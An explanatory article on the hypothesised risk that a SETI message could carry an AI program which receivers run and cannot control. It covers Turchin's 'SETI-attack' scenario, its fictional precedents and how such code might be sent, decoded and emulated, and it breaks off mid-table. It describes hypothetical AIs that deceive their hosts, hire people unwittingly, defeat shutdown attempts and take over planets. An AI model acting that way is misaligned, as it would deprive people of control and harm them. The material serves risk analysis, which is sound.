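# The risk of building an AI from an alien message

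## What is the scenario, and who proposed it?

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the attempt to find signs of technology beyond Earth. Researchers look for radio signals and other traces, such as flashes of laser light, but send no signals themselves. The first search was in 1960, when the American astronomer Frank Drake pointed an 85-foot radio telescope in West Virginia at two nearby Sun-like stars and found no artificial signal (Charbonneau, *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, 2024). Many searches have followed, and none has found a message. This is weak evidence that there is nothing to find, because radio surveys have covered only a modest share of the few hundred thousand nearby stars that astronomers ought to observe, according to *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026).

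A few writers have asked what would happen if a search for alien signals found one that contained a computer program. They worry that the program might be an artificial intelligence (AI), that somebody on Earth would run it, and that nobody could then control it.

### From detection to loss of control

The most detailed version of the scenario comes from the Russian researcher Alexey Turchin, in a 2018 paper titled *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*. Astronomers pick up a signal that no natural source could produce. Analysts find that it carries data and work out how to read it. One part of the data describes a simple computer, and another part is a program for that computer. Somebody builds the computer or, more likely, imitates it in software on an ordinary machine, and runs the program.

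The program turns out to be an AI that is better than its hosts at the skills that determine who is in control. In Turchin's scenario, it reaches the internet, earns money there, and hires people who don't know what they are working for. Once it controls enough equipment, it no longer depends on humans. It then turns the matter of the solar system, possibly including the Earth, into a transmitter that sends the same message to other stars. Turchin calls the use of such a self-copying message a "SETI-attack".

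The program could be a seed AI, an idea Turchin borrows from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A seed AI is a small program that can learn and improve itself until it becomes far more capable, while keeping its original goal. If it improves enough, it becomes a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Turchin thinks a weaker AI could do the same damage, even without consciousness or creativity, if it could win several contests against humans and had superhuman expertise in astrophysics, electronics, computer science and game theory.

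The AI would also have to be misaligned, which means that its goals conflict with the interests of the people it affects, whether or not anyone intended harm. As well as a hostile sender, Turchin describes one who means no harm. This sender transmits a research program that studies its hosts' world and reports home, but errors turn the program into something that behaves like a cancer.

### Two kinds of signal

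*Beyond the Beacon*, an October 2026 paper by the Manchester astrophysicist Michael Garrett, centres on the difference between two kinds of signal that astronomers might find. A beacon is built to attract notice and may convey nothing except that someone sent it. An information-rich signal is one from which receivers can recover data, images or machine-readable content. Garrett observes that most people who imagine a detection picture a beacon. He calls a beacon "a fact rather than a practical resource", since nobody can run it, copy it or build anything from it.

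The Wow! signal, recorded by a telescope in Ohio, was a single tone with no detectable information in it. In *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, a piece of science journalism, Cooper (2026) concludes from this that detecting a signal cannot hurt anyone who cannot recover its content. He adds that if the Wow! signal was extraterrestrial, it may have come from so far away that the telescope picked up only the raw energy of the transmission and missed any message it carried.

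Astronomers may not know at first which kind of signal they have. Garrett expects the information to emerge in stages. Analysts would first notice some structure that a pure tone lacks, then extract a stream of symbols, and interpret them later, perhaps much later. A strong, narrow tone might accompany a weaker, broader-band signal that only deeper observations reveal. Turchin's attacker deliberately uses much the same arrangement. It sets up something conspicuous, such as a star inside a vast artificial structure, which astronomers could notice from thousands of light-years away or much further. It also places a far weaker radio source nearby to carry the actual data, which people who study the beacon will find sooner or later.

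### Why listening is the activity at issue

Most of the public argument about contact with aliens has concerned messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), or deliberately sending messages to possible civilisations elsewhere. The objection is that whoever transmits may reveal their existence to someone dangerous. Only listening looks like the safe option because it reveals nothing.

Turchin argues that listening for alien messages is more dangerous than sending them, for three reasons. First, a message from Earth takes 1,000 years to reach a star 1,000 light-years away, and any consequence takes at least another 1,000 years to come back, but a program sent from that star 1,000 years ago could be reaching Earth today. Second, signals can come from places too remote for any practical visit, so listening exposes humanity to many more stars and civilisations than could ever send a ship.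 Third, a kind of natural selection makes the messages that prompt recipients to rebroadcast them the most common. The first two arguments depend on little more than the speed of light. The third is much easier to doubt because it depends on there being enough civilisations, spaced in the right way, for messages to spread from one to the next.

The danger comes from running a program sent in the message. The radio waves that carry the program are harmless, and the recorded program does nothing until someone runs it. Listening still matters because it gives people a program to run, and Turchin doubts that everyone who has a copy will leave it alone.

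Most people who work in SETI are not worried by this scenario. Turchin reports that Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, told him that he knew of the risk and did not consider it serious. Garrett has taken the risk more seriously and told Cooper that "the concern is legitimate". According to Cooper, though, Garrett shares the field's broad view that SETI is not dangerous. Cooper thinks that view is compatible with SETI carrying a small risk.

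### The five parts of the message

Turchin divides the message that would carry out a SETI-attack into five parts:

- **Beacon.** It attracts the attention of astronomers and leads them to the main message.
- **Language primer.** It teaches the receivers to read what follows. Turchin's earlier working draft, *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, has it consist of images.
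- **Bait.** It promises a benefit or warns of a threat, so that the receivers will want to build the machine.
- **Computer blueprint.** It describes a simple computer on which the program will run.
- **Program.** This is the AI itself, or the seed from which the AI grows.

Of the five, Turchin regards only the program as essential. The others tell the receivers that they are looking at a program, what hardware it needs and why they should run it. Receivers who could work these things out for themselves would not need to be told.

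Turchin thinks the message could often work without a blueprint, bait or a beacon. The simplest general-purpose computers are mathematical objects with only a few possible designs. The standard example is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Turchin counts as having six commands. Engineers anywhere might arrive at something similar, so he expects humans to recognise code for such a machine without a blueprint and run it on a simulated version. He thinks bait is unnecessary because, if tens of thousands of people had a copy of the program, somebody would probably start it out of curiosity. The message also doesn't need a beacon if astronomers happen to find the data signal directly.

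This shows that the other four parts are not logically necessary, but not that a sender could safely leave them out. Garrett notes that highly compressed data can be practically indistinguishable from noise. If a sender transmitted only the program, compressed as much as possible to save transmission time, Earth's telescopes might receive it without anyone noticing. A sender who wanted results would presumably include the other four parts.

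### How the idea developed

The scenario first appeared as fiction, in the 1961 BBC television serial *A for Andromeda*, which the astronomer Fred Hoyle created and wrote with John Elliot. Within a few years, scientists in the field were worrying about AI that a civilisation builds for itself, rather than AI built from an alien message. In 1965 the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky warned that developing civilisations face crises, any of which might be fatal, and gave the creation of artificial intelligent beings as an example.

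The computer scientist John McCarthy came closer in July 1970. In his notes for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Interstellar Communication* (McCarthy 1970), he raised the possibility that humans might communicate with an artificial intelligence. His chapter in Ponnamperuma and Cameron's collection *Interstellar Communication* (1974) goes further into what such a being would be like. McCarthy expected intelligent beings everywhere to reason in similar ways, since the problems determine the methods. He thought their goals could differ much more, and his examples include beings with a drive to expand, who might convert as much of the universe as possible into their own substance. This description fits the AI in Turchin's scenario fairly well. However, McCarthy pictured humans exchanging messages with a mind that stayed where it was, and did not suggest that the mind itself could be sent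 as a message.

AI then came up at the first US–Soviet conference on the search, held at Byurakan in Soviet Armenia. Byurakan Astrophysical Observatory's *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* dates the conference to 6–11 September 1971. Both countries' academies of sciences sponsored it, and 28 Soviet scientists, 15 Americans and 4 people from other nations took part, according to daviddarling.info. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky was among them, according to Horizon Weekly's *The soviet-era conference in Armenia on communicating with aliens*. Charbonneau writes that the topic one afternoon was AI and how it might revolutionise or destroy the world. She gives the discussion a single sentence and names no speaker, so her account doesn't establish that the idea of the alien blueprint originated there. Her description fits Shklovsky's concern at least as well as it fits the blueprint.

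Six weeks before the meeting, a letter from Cornell University (1971) to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg expressed the hope that Hoyle would attend, but it is not evidence that he did. If he had, the co-author of *A for Andromeda* would have been among people discussing whether AI might destroy the world.

The roboticist Hans Moravec combined these ideas in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In Turchin's summary, humans conducting SETI download a program from space that contains an AI. It offers its new owner attractive opportunities, deceives him, and makes millions of copies of itself. It then destroys its host and uses the captured planet's resources to send offspring to many other planets. Turchin likens the strategy to that of a virus or a digger wasp (an insect whose young feed on prey caught by their mother). In Moravec's version, the program doesn't need to be hostile to humanity. It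 takes over planets because that is how it reproduces, and the programs a listener is likely to receive are those that reproduce well.

Richard Carrigan, of the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory near Chicago, later argued in papers from 2004 and 2006 that signals from space might need decontaminating. Turchin developed his scenario over several versions, including a 2013 text, the working draft that revised it, and the 2018 paper. In an earlier forum version, *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, he said that he had spent only a month on the problem, and that a civilisation with far greater intelligence and millions of years to think could surely improve on his plan. Turchin wrote both the five-part list and the fullest argument that self-copying messages should outnumber honest ones, so both rest mostly on one author's work.

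Also in 2018, the astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned argued that nobody can decontaminate a complex message with certainty. In *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (Centauri Dreams, 2021), Brian McConnell, who writes on how to decode alien messages, discussed signals that contain runnable programs. Matthew Barnett tried to estimate the risk in 2022.

Garrett's paper is the newest of these works. He chairs the SETI Committee of the International Academy of Astronautics and led the group that prepared the 2026 revision of its Declaration of Principles, the voluntary rules for handling a possible detection. The paper is mainly about competition among states and companies to decode a valuable signal. He briefly discusses executing instructions that nobody understands, which he calls the "more speculative" case, and says that few studies have dealt directly with information-rich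 signals of any kind.

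## How closely does it follow A for Andromeda and other fiction?

Turchin's scenario resembles *A for Andromeda*, and he credits Hoyle with the idea of an attack through SETI signals. The BBC broadcast the serial in seven weekly episodes from 3 October to 14 November 1961, to an average audience of 9.6 million. Hoyle supplied the story, inspired by Drake's 1960 search. Elliot turned it into scripts and then into a novel, which was published in 1962 under both names.

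The BBC later discarded its recordings of *A for Andromeda*, and only the sixth episode survives nearly complete. Plot summaries therefore have to rely mostly on the scripts, the novel and photographs of the broadcasts, and they disagree on some details.

### The plot

The story opens in 1970, when a powerful new British radio telescope picks up dots and dashes from the direction of Andromeda. John Fleming, one of the young scientists who designed the telescope, realises that they are binary code. *Static Connection* (Nicoll, 2018) lists the message's three parts as the design for a computer, a program to run on it and data for the program to use. In a line quoted in Sixties City's *A for Andromeda*, Fleming calls the message "a do-it-yourself kit" and warns that it isn't human.

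The government builds the computer on a military base at Thorness, in Scotland. Once running, the machine tries to find out where it is. In the novel, according to a review in Caltech's *Books* column, it prints figures that the scientists recognise as the spacings between hydrogen's energy levels. They feed that answer back in, and it prints the structure of carbon, then of protein molecules. By the end of the exchange it knows the chemistry of life on Earth.

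The computer then gives instructions for making living cells, and the biologist Madeleine Dawnay follows them. Her work leads to Cyclops, a creature with a single large eye, but the computer can't learn enough about people through it. According to the *Radio Times* synopsis of the fifth episode, which survives in BFI's *The Murderer*, the computer compels an assistant called Christine to take hold of an exposed terminal so that it can learn more about humanity, and the shock kills her. It then gives instructions for a human embryo, which grows within months into a woman who looks like Christine. The staff name her Andromeda, and she acts as the computer's agent.

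By now the machine is too useful to give up. A foreign power has been flying missiles over Britain in a show of strength, and Andromeda designs an interceptor that destroys one. She also develops an enzyme that heals injured cells. The government sells the rights to a sinister conglomerate called Intel, which Hoyle and Elliot named several years before the real chip-maker existed. According to SF Encyclopedia's *A for Andromeda*, ministers decide to exploit Andromeda and the computer as fully as they can despite Fleming's doubts. Nicoll explains that they do this because whichever nation owns the computer will dominate the world. Andromeda is open about the plan, telling the team that humans will "go the way of the dinosaurs".

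Fleming and Dawnay try to regain control by entering a program meant to convince the computer that Andromeda is dead. Andromeda finds the program and reverses it. The computer retaliates by corrupting the formula for the enzyme, which makes Dawnay and her assistants ill. Fleming works out a cure, but the military now runs the project and won't stop it. He gets into the computer room and destroys the machine with an axe. Andromeda, free of its influence, burns the only copies of the message. Soldiers chase her and Fleming to a nearby island, where she falls into a deep pool and apparently drowns.

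Turchin's short summary gives a different ending, in which the main characters kill the girl by destroying the computer. The fuller accounts agree that she outlives the computer long enough to burn the plans, and the sequel reveals that she survived the pool too. The BBC's 2006 remake changes the ending again, and Vineyard (2022), in *A for Andromeda [and] Andromeda Breakthrough*, says this version leaves no room for the sequel.

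The accounts also differ on where the signal comes from. SF Encyclopedia places the source in the Andromeda Galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, while Caltech's reviewer gives a distance of 200 million light-years. A synopsis on a Monash University site, *A for Andromeda*, gives both the galaxy and a distance of 200 light-years, which cannot both be right. Time magazine's review of the novel gives a thousand million million miles, or about 170 light-years. At that distance, the source would be a star in our own galaxy, in the constellation Andromeda, and this is probably the intended source. If so, the story fits Turchin's theory poorly on this point. He considers a star 1,600 light-years away too close for a SETI-attack, because a civilisation that near could spread by travelling.

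### Which steps match

The two sequences run in parallel until the program starts to act, and then they diverge.

| Step | *A for Andromeda* | Turchin's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A new telescope picks up the message directly | A conspicuous beacon leads astronomers to a weaker data signal |
| Contents | Computer design, program, data | Language primer, bait, computer blueprint, program |
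| Construction | The government builds one physical machine | Somebody imitates the computer in software |
| Learning about Earth | The computer questions its builders and kills Christine | The AI reads the internet |
| Acting in the world | The computer works through Andromeda | The AI earns money and hires people |
| Goal | Replacing humans with another intelligence | Broadcasting the message again |
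| Ending | Fleming smashes the machine | The AI turns the solar system into a transmitter |

The most important difference is in the last row. Fleming can win with an axe because there is only one machine and nobody can build another. For security reasons, the base keeps every copy of the design in one safe, so Andromeda can destroy them all. The signal has also stopped by 1972, so nobody can record it again.

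Hoyle and Elliot saw how fragile this arrangement was. Their 1962 sequel, *The Andromeda Breakthrough*, undoes the original serial's happy ending. It begins with a second computer already running in a Middle Eastern oil state. Its builders used plans stolen from the Scottish original, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Andromeda Breakthrough, The*. An international cartel uses the machine in a bid for world domination, and bacteria it designed get into the oceans and change the world's weather.

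In both serials, the computer is a large machine that a government or a rich company has to build. In Turchin's scenario nobody has to build it, because software could imitate the alien computer at trillions of operations per second. Anyone with the file could then start a copy, and an AI with an internet connection might copy itself. How much this matters depends on the hardware the program needs. Copies that ran only in the largest data centres would be almost as easy to find as the machine at Thorness. But if the program could run on a laptop, destroying one computer with an axe, as happens in *A for Andromeda*, would not stop the other copies.

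The stories also differ in what persuades people. Turchin puts the inducement in the message, but none of the three parts in Nicoll's list is a promise or a warning. The British government builds the computer without knowing its purpose, and the missiles and medicines come later, as reasons not to switch it off. That order is arguably more realistic, because a weapon that has already worked is better evidence that the machine can deliver than a stranger's promise would be. It is still no evidence of what the machine will do next.

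The goals differ too. The computer at Thorness aims to replace humanity, and in accounts of the plot it doesn't send the message on to anyone else. Turchin took the method of attack from Hoyle, but Moravec's program is a much closer precedent for one that spreads from one civilisation to the next.

The sequel also changes the senders' motive. They turn out to be giving other worlds beneficial shocks, because civilisations around yellow stars tend to wipe themselves out. SF Encyclopedia calls this implausible, and the blog Oikofuge calls it an unconvincing and contrived twist. It may well be weak drama, but it gives the story a well-meaning sender and a machine that nearly ruins the planet, and that machine would still count as misaligned despite the sender's good intentions.

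### Other stories about dangerous messages

In several later stories, the message contains biological instructions but no computer design. In *Pluribus*, an Apple TV series that began in 2025, astronomers detect a repeating signal from about 600 light-years away that contains instructions for making an RNA virus. Scientists make the virus, and it escapes and joins all but 13 people into a hive mind. In the 1995 film *Species*, the senders first supply a method for making limitless fuel, which suggests that they are friendly. They also send DNA and instructions for combining it with human DNA. The resulting hybrid kills people and tries to breed.

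Cooper points out a difficulty with such plots. Viruses on Earth are closely adapted to the organisms they infect, and a sender hundreds of light-years away would know nothing about human biology. A computer virus likewise has to fit the machine it attacks. *A for Andromeda* avoids the difficulty because the computer starts with no information about humans and designs an organism only after they have answered its questions. The senders need to know only that somebody will be able to build a computer. This is a good reason to take a message containing an AI more seriously than one containing a virus, and Cooper also considers the AI a far greater risk.

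Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985) has almost the same premise as Hoyle's but reaches the opposite conclusion about the danger. Astronomers receive instructions for a machine whose purpose nobody knows, and some people fear that it is a weapon or the work of the devil. Sagan's characters decide that hostile aliens would have simpler ways to destroy life on Earth, and they build it. The machine carries a small crew across the galaxy to meet the senders and then brings them home. The builders know no more about their machine than the builders at Thorness know about theirs, and they come to no harm because Sagan made the senders kind.

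In James Gunn's *The Listeners* (1972) the message is harmless as well. It holds the collected knowledge of an extinct species, whose automated transmitters are still sending it. Nobody is left to explain what the senders wanted, and the same could be true of a real message that had travelled for thousands of years.

In Stanisław Lem's *His Master's Voice* (1968), scientists struggle to interpret a transmission, and Lem never settles what it means. Turchin says the message seems to encode some form of intelligence, while Cooper notes that the novel touches on instructions for making potentially dangerous substances. Cooper thinks a real message could quite possibly stay just as ambiguous. In that case, the danger would be limited to whatever fragments people thought they understood well enough to try.

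In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, people find a hostile AI in an old archive rather than in a radio signal. Turchin calls this kind of discovery space archaeology, and the danger in it doesn't depend on radio.

### What fiction can and cannot show

Oikofuge quotes an exchange from the novel of *A for Andromeda* that shows the main limit of fiction as evidence. A government minister asks Fleming whether distant beings who have never had contact with Earth would send a design for a kind of machine that humans happen to possess. "Is it likely?" he asks. Fleming answers, "It's what happened." That settles the matter within the story, because Hoyle and Elliot wrote it so that the signal arrives. It isn't evidence that such a message is likely in the real world, where none has arrived.

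In 1961 the *Radio Times* described the serial as "soundly based on mathematical possibility". Hoyle's reputation as an astronomer gave that claim some weight, but a possible event can still be extremely unlikely. Each step added to a plot makes the sequence easier to picture but less probable, because one more thing has to go a particular way. Writers also need something to go wrong, since a story in which the scientists built nothing would have been hard to stretch to seven episodes. Cooper says that *Pluribus* and earlier stories take a small risk and exploit it as a storytelling device.

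The number of such stories isn't evidence either, because many of them borrow from each other. Oikofuge regards the set-up of *Species* as essentially an uncredited reworking of *A for Andromeda*, and Turchin names Hoyle as a source, so agreement between Turchin's scenario and Hoyle's plot shouldn't be counted as two independent conclusions. A count of stories would also have to include *Contact* and *The Listeners* as counterexamples.

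A story can lay out a chain of decisions and suggest why people might make each of them. At Thorness, people choose to build the computer, to grow the organisms it describes, and to keep it running after Christine's death. Rivalry with other countries and the value of the results explain much of this. These explanations are claims about how governments and scientists behave, so evidence from real cases can support or undermine them. A story can also reveal an assumption that its plot needs, as the sequel does when it turns out that somebody has stolen the plans.

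Turchin makes a stronger claim for scenarios, based on computer security. He argues that finding one hole is enough to prove a system vulnerable, while proving it safe requires closing every hole, so an error in his scenario would not show that SETI is safe. The logic is sound, but it helps him only if the hole he describes is real. A security researcher can prove that a hole exists by breaking into the actual system. Turchin has no alien program to run, so he can't show that this one does, and Hoyle's scenario has the same limitation.

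The scenario's origin in television doesn't count against it, because whether a working program could cross interstellar space by radio depends on physics and computing. To refute the scenario, a critic has to find a step that fails. One candidate is how easily Fleming reads a message from beings who share no language with him.

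## Could an AI be sent by radio and run by people who share no language with its makers?

In *A for Andromeda*, Fleming recognises the signal as binary code, and the scientists can soon read the design it contains. Real receivers would start with a stream of symbols and no dictionary. Whether they could produce a running AI from it depends on how much of the work they do themselves. Some writers have suggested that a signal could infect a computer on its own while astronomers were analysing it. Others suggest only that a message could teach people to build or simulate a machine and then run the program on purpose. The arguments against infection are strong, but most do not apply if people help.

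### Could a signal infect a computer by itself?

Richard Carrigan raised the possibility at a 2002 conference that an alien signal could infect computers on Earth. The abstract of *The Ultimate Hacker* (Carrigan, 2004) compares harmful signals to biological contamination from space. According to SC Media's *ET could hack internet*, he was worried about SETI@home, a University of California, Berkeley project that sent recorded radio data over the internet to volunteers, whose home computers searched it for signals. Millions of machines took part, so harmful data that reached the telescope could have spread around the world before anyone had looked at it. Carrigan knew the usual objection, that the peculiar logic and code of Earth's computers form "an impenetrable firewall", and he wanted people to test that claim.

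Programmers agreed with the objection, and Turchin reports two of their arguments: that computers keep data and programs in separate regions of memory, and that nobody could guess the structure of human programming languages without having seen them. But the separation can be breached by a buffer overflow, a common attack in which a program receives more data than it has set aside room for. The excess spills into neighbouring memory and can overwrite the address of the next instruction. An attacker who chooses the new address well can make the computer run the attacker's data as a program.

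The programmers' case therefore rests on the attacker's ignorance. Marcus Leech, a Canadian security specialist, tried to quantify it in December 2005. He had been security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, according to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005). Leech's *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis* assumes that the sender knows Earth's computers use binary, eight-bit bytes and roughly 32-bit addresses, and that the astronomers record every bit. The sender must still guess how the target program arranges its memory, for which Leech allows 100 million possibilities, and which address to write, for which he allows a billion. Each attempt therefore has one chance in 100 million billion of succeeding, and trying every combination at 10 kilobytes a second would take about 80 million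 years.

The attacker also needs instructions that will run on an unknown processor. Leech allows 800 bytes for a virus that spreads and then destroys, and he puts the overall odds at one in a number with about 2,008 zeros. He rounds the number of possible 800-byte strings, which has about 1,927 digits, up to one with 2,000 zeros, but the error makes no practical difference. His assumption that the sender writes instructions at random matters more. Someone who knew the processor would write them correctly, as hackers on Earth do, so the odds mostly show how much an attacker would gain from knowing the processor.

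A distant sender could hardly have up-to-date knowledge of our computers. Someone 50 light-years away would be studying broadcasts that left Earth 50 years earlier, and the attack would take another 50 years to arrive, so it would be aimed at hardware a century out of date. In io9's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?*, Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student in Berkeley's SETI group, admitted that his group didn't check incoming data as strictly as a security-conscious programmer might, and that a sender with very deep knowledge of the group's software might be able to cause an overflow. But he said a sender who knew that much would do better to attack satellite ground stations or mobile phones. The astronomer Milan Ćirković was more worried, but he accepted that an alien virus would have to be "general to a fantastic degree", and that general viruses work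 less well than specialised ones.

A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) argued that if a signal did work as a virus, that would be strong evidence that it came from Earth. The reader thought a Trojan horse made much more sense, because a message could describe the computer needed to run it. Carrigan's 2006 paper also includes this possibility, although Turchin reports that Carrigan never gave up the idea of direct infection.

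### Teaching people to build the machine

Leech's calculation doesn't apply to a message that includes its own computer design. A distant hacker lacks knowledge of Earth's processors, but the sender of such a message doesn't need it. The receivers know how their own processors work, and they can write software that imitates the alien machine from its description.

To get the description across, Turchin's sender starts with pictures. The sender scans each picture line by line, as early television did, and transmits it as 0s and 1s, with one marker at the end of every line and another at the end of the picture. Turchin notes that eyes have evolved independently 50 to 100 times on Earth, and he concludes that any species able to build a radio receiver could almost certainly understand flat images. The next pictures each show a photograph of an electronic component beside a symbol for it. After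 introducing symbols for transistors, resistors and capacitors, or for logic gates (small circuits that combine 0s and 1s), the sender can use them to draw the circuit of a simple computer. Turchin thinks a few tens of transistors or gates would be enough. The sender then transmits the program, perhaps on a separate frequency.

Pictures are probably the easy part of the message to decode. McConnell (2021) explains in *Communicating With Aliens* that a digital image is a grid of numbers. The receivers have to guess the grid's width, the number of bits per pixel and the order of the bits, but a computer can try all the likely combinations. A picture of a planet helps because a round shape on a black background stands out even in raw data, and a squashed circle is a sign of a wrong guess. If the sender includes a picture of a nebula that both sides can see, the receivers can use it to check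 the colours.

The components are harder to convey. Turchin assumes that anyone with radio will recognise a transistor, but people on Earth built radio telescopes with vacuum tubes before the transistor was invented. Paul Fitzpatrick, whose background is in machine vision, also doubts the use of pictures. He writes in CosmicOS's *Sending the lambda calculus into deep space* that he is very sceptical that people understand how differently another intelligence might perceive a flat image.

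A sender could avoid both problems by starting from arithmetic. In an example from McConnell's Centauri Dreams essay on alien programs, a reader who sees "1 ? 1 = 2", "1 ? 2 = 3" and "2 ? 2 = 4" soon works out that the unknown symbol means addition. Similar puzzles can teach subtraction, multiplication and comparison. A programming language needs only a few more things: brackets to group symbols, a way to choose the next step based on whether a condition is true, a way to store and retrieve numbers, and a way to name a series of steps for reuse.

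Fitzpatrick built a working example, CosmicOS, which he started in 2005 or 2006 while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to CosmicOS's *Coding for contact*, the message is 303,242 symbols long, uses an alphabet of four symbols and compresses to about 25 kilobytes. It moves from basic mathematics and logic to conditions, lists and sets. It also describes computers in two ways, by rules for changing symbols, with a model of a Turing machine in section 34, and by wiring, with simulated circuits of logic gates in section 44.

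Most of CosmicOS is code that the reader can run. Fitzpatrick sees this as an advantage, because readers can either study how a piece of code works or just learn from examples what it does. They can also run experiments that the message never mentions. He concedes that they will need a computer, but he finds it hard to imagine anyone detecting the message without good hardware.

A sender might include programs without intending to send an AI. McConnell shows that compression can shrink a 27-megabyte photograph of the Earth 66-fold, with some loss of detail. Receivers need the decompression method to view the picture, so the sender has a good reason to transmit that method as a program. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, add that nobody could plausibly carry out billions of decompression steps by hand. Receivers might therefore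 run alien code just to look at the pictures, well before deciding whether to run an AI.

### Why one computer can imitate another

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a fixed table of rules. For example, if the machine is in state 3 and the square holds a 1, a rule might make it write a 0, move one square left and go to state 5. The mathematician Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine of this kind, called a universal machine, can imitate all the others. Its tape holds a description of the other machine's rules, followed by that machine's data. The universal machine repeatedly looks up the rule that applies and carries it out on the data. Ordinary computers are universal too, except that their memory is limited.

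All universal computers can do the same calculations, so the program determines what is calculated, and the hardware mostly determines how long it takes. McConnell gives the example of the sine function, which a programmer can approximate using only basic arithmetic. Far more complicated programs can also be broken down into a small set of basic operations. Anyone who implements those operations correctly can run the whole program without understanding it, just as people look at compressed photographs without knowing how the compression works.

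To emulate an alien computer, a programmer would set aside memory to represent its tape and write a short routine for each of its commands. A loop would then fetch each command and call the matching routine. Old video games run on modern phones in much this way. Emulation is slow because the host computer has to carry out several steps, sometimes a great many, for each command. A bare Turing machine is especially slow, since it has to move along the tape one square at a time to reach its data. Turchin suggests that the sender could begin with a small loader program that either describes a faster computer or translates the main program into more efficient instructions. A universal computer can run the program if it has enough time and memory, but the program may not produce anything within a human lifetime.

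### What happened when people tried to decode such messages

*Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes an experiment in which Michael Busch wrote a message of about 75 kilobits, without pictures, and Rachel Reddick tried to read it. Her copy lacked the first 10 to 20 per cent of the message and about 2 per cent of the rest, as if a telescope had started receiving late and sometimes broken down. Because Busch had repeated the contents about three times on average, the gaps did little harm.

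Reddick noticed that two strings appeared far more often than any others, and in almost equal numbers, and she correctly inferred that they were opening and closing brackets. Then she worked out the signs for "equals" and "does not equal", the notation for numbers, and arithmetic. She had the most trouble moving from mathematics to physics, where she had to recognise quantities such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. After about twelve hours, mostly with pencil and paper, she had decoded descriptions of the Sun, the planets and the Earth's atmosphere. Five undergraduates also tried, for no more than an hour each. Three found the brackets, and two of those got as far as the notation for whole numbers.

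A programming contest in 2020 came closer to an alien blueprint. The organisers posted messages from an imaginary civilisation, and the contestants decoded them together. Their record of the work, *Message From Space*, lists 42 lessons that lead from numbers and equality through functions and lists to drawing pictures and exchanging data. According to a blogger's account, *ICFPC 2020* (2020), the last lesson, "Galaxy", went with a huge message that turned out to be a program in the language the earlier messages had taught, and it was unclear at first what to do with it. The contestants had learned an unfamiliar language and run a large program in it without knowing exactly what it was for. However, this was a game, and they had no reason to distrust the organisers.

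Both exercises were much easier than decoding a message from another species would be. Reddick had learned the same physics as Busch, and she took a shortcut by recognising the chemical formula for water. Several of the contest's lessons covered operations that specialists in functional programming, the contest's subject, already knew by name. According to *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017), nobody on Earth can run a truly blind test, because that would take two civilisations that had developed astronomy independently. These successes are evidence that the teaching method works between humans, but only weak evidence that it would work between species.

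### Could strangers understand it at all?

A sender who broadcasts to everyone has to write for readers with unknown senses and habits of thought, and there may be no message that most of them could understand. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011) warns that more complex messages are probably harder to decode, and an AI would be about as complex as a message could get. Researchers can observe other species on Earth, which they couldn't do with the senders of a message, and they have still been slow to understand those species' calls. McConnell describes how researchers worked out some prairie dog alarm calls by watching how the calls changed as different intruders approached, but nobody has matched whale calls to meanings.

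McConnell answers that the sender of a deliberate message would design it to be easy to follow, whereas whales aren't trying to explain themselves to humans. This is a fairly good answer for a program. He expects inner experiences, such as sweetness or hunger, to stay hard to convey, but a program doesn't have to mention them. It consists of numbers and rules for changing them, and the receivers can test their reading, because the worked examples will come out wrong if they have misunderstood a symbol. The difficulty of communicating with strangers is a bigger obstacle for the bait than for the code, because a promise to cure diseases or a warning about an enemy needs a much richer vocabulary than a circuit diagram does.

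The objection also bears on how many civilisations could understand a message. Turchin expects senders to write messages that most typical civilisations will easily understand, but there is no evidence for this. An intelligent species might never have invented programming. Even so, the risk to Earth depends only on whether humans can read the message, however few other civilisations can.

Running alien code is easier than understanding it, because the receivers need only the basic operations to run it. Some programmers doubt that humans could understand such code. A reader of McConnell's essay, who had written scientific software for over 13 years, said he often struggled with code that he or his colleagues had written recently. Another reader replied that people regularly take apart malicious programs designed to be confusing. Being able to run the program would not guarantee that the receivers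 could find out beforehand what it would do.

### How long would an AI take to send?

Carrigan argued in 2006 that even current technology can send large amounts of information cheaply at the speed of light. According to a summary in Centauri Dreams, his rough estimates were 1 gigabyte for a desktop operating system, 0.05 gigabytes for the useful content of the human genome, and 1 to 10 gigabytes for an education through graduate school. Turchin credits him with an estimate of about 1 gigabyte for a human mind, which is an order-of-magnitude guess that nobody has measured. Turchin also cites him for an estimate of 2.5 gigabytes for personal memory alone.

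Turchin proposes a signal of 100 bits a second that repeats within about a year. He puts its yearly capacity at around 1 gigabit, but a year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the signal would carry about 3.2 gigabits, or 0.4 gigabytes. To send a full gigabyte in a year, the sender would need about 250 bits a second. Astronomers sent the Arecibo message from Puerto Rico in 1974 at only 10 bits a second, but both of these rates are far below the 100 kilobits a second or so that Carrigan assumed a sender could manage. Leech rejected Carrigan's claims about viruses but did not dispute that rate.

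A sender might prefer to transmit a finished AI. Garrett suggested to Cooper that an alien civilisation could send a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, which might give people great insight into the senders' world. Such a model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers its developers adjust during training. A model with an assumed trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes.

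| Contents | Size | Time at 100 bits a second | Time at 100 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosmicOS, compressed | 25 kilobytes | 33 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Human genome, on Carrigan's estimate | 0.05 gigabytes | 46 days | 67 minutes |
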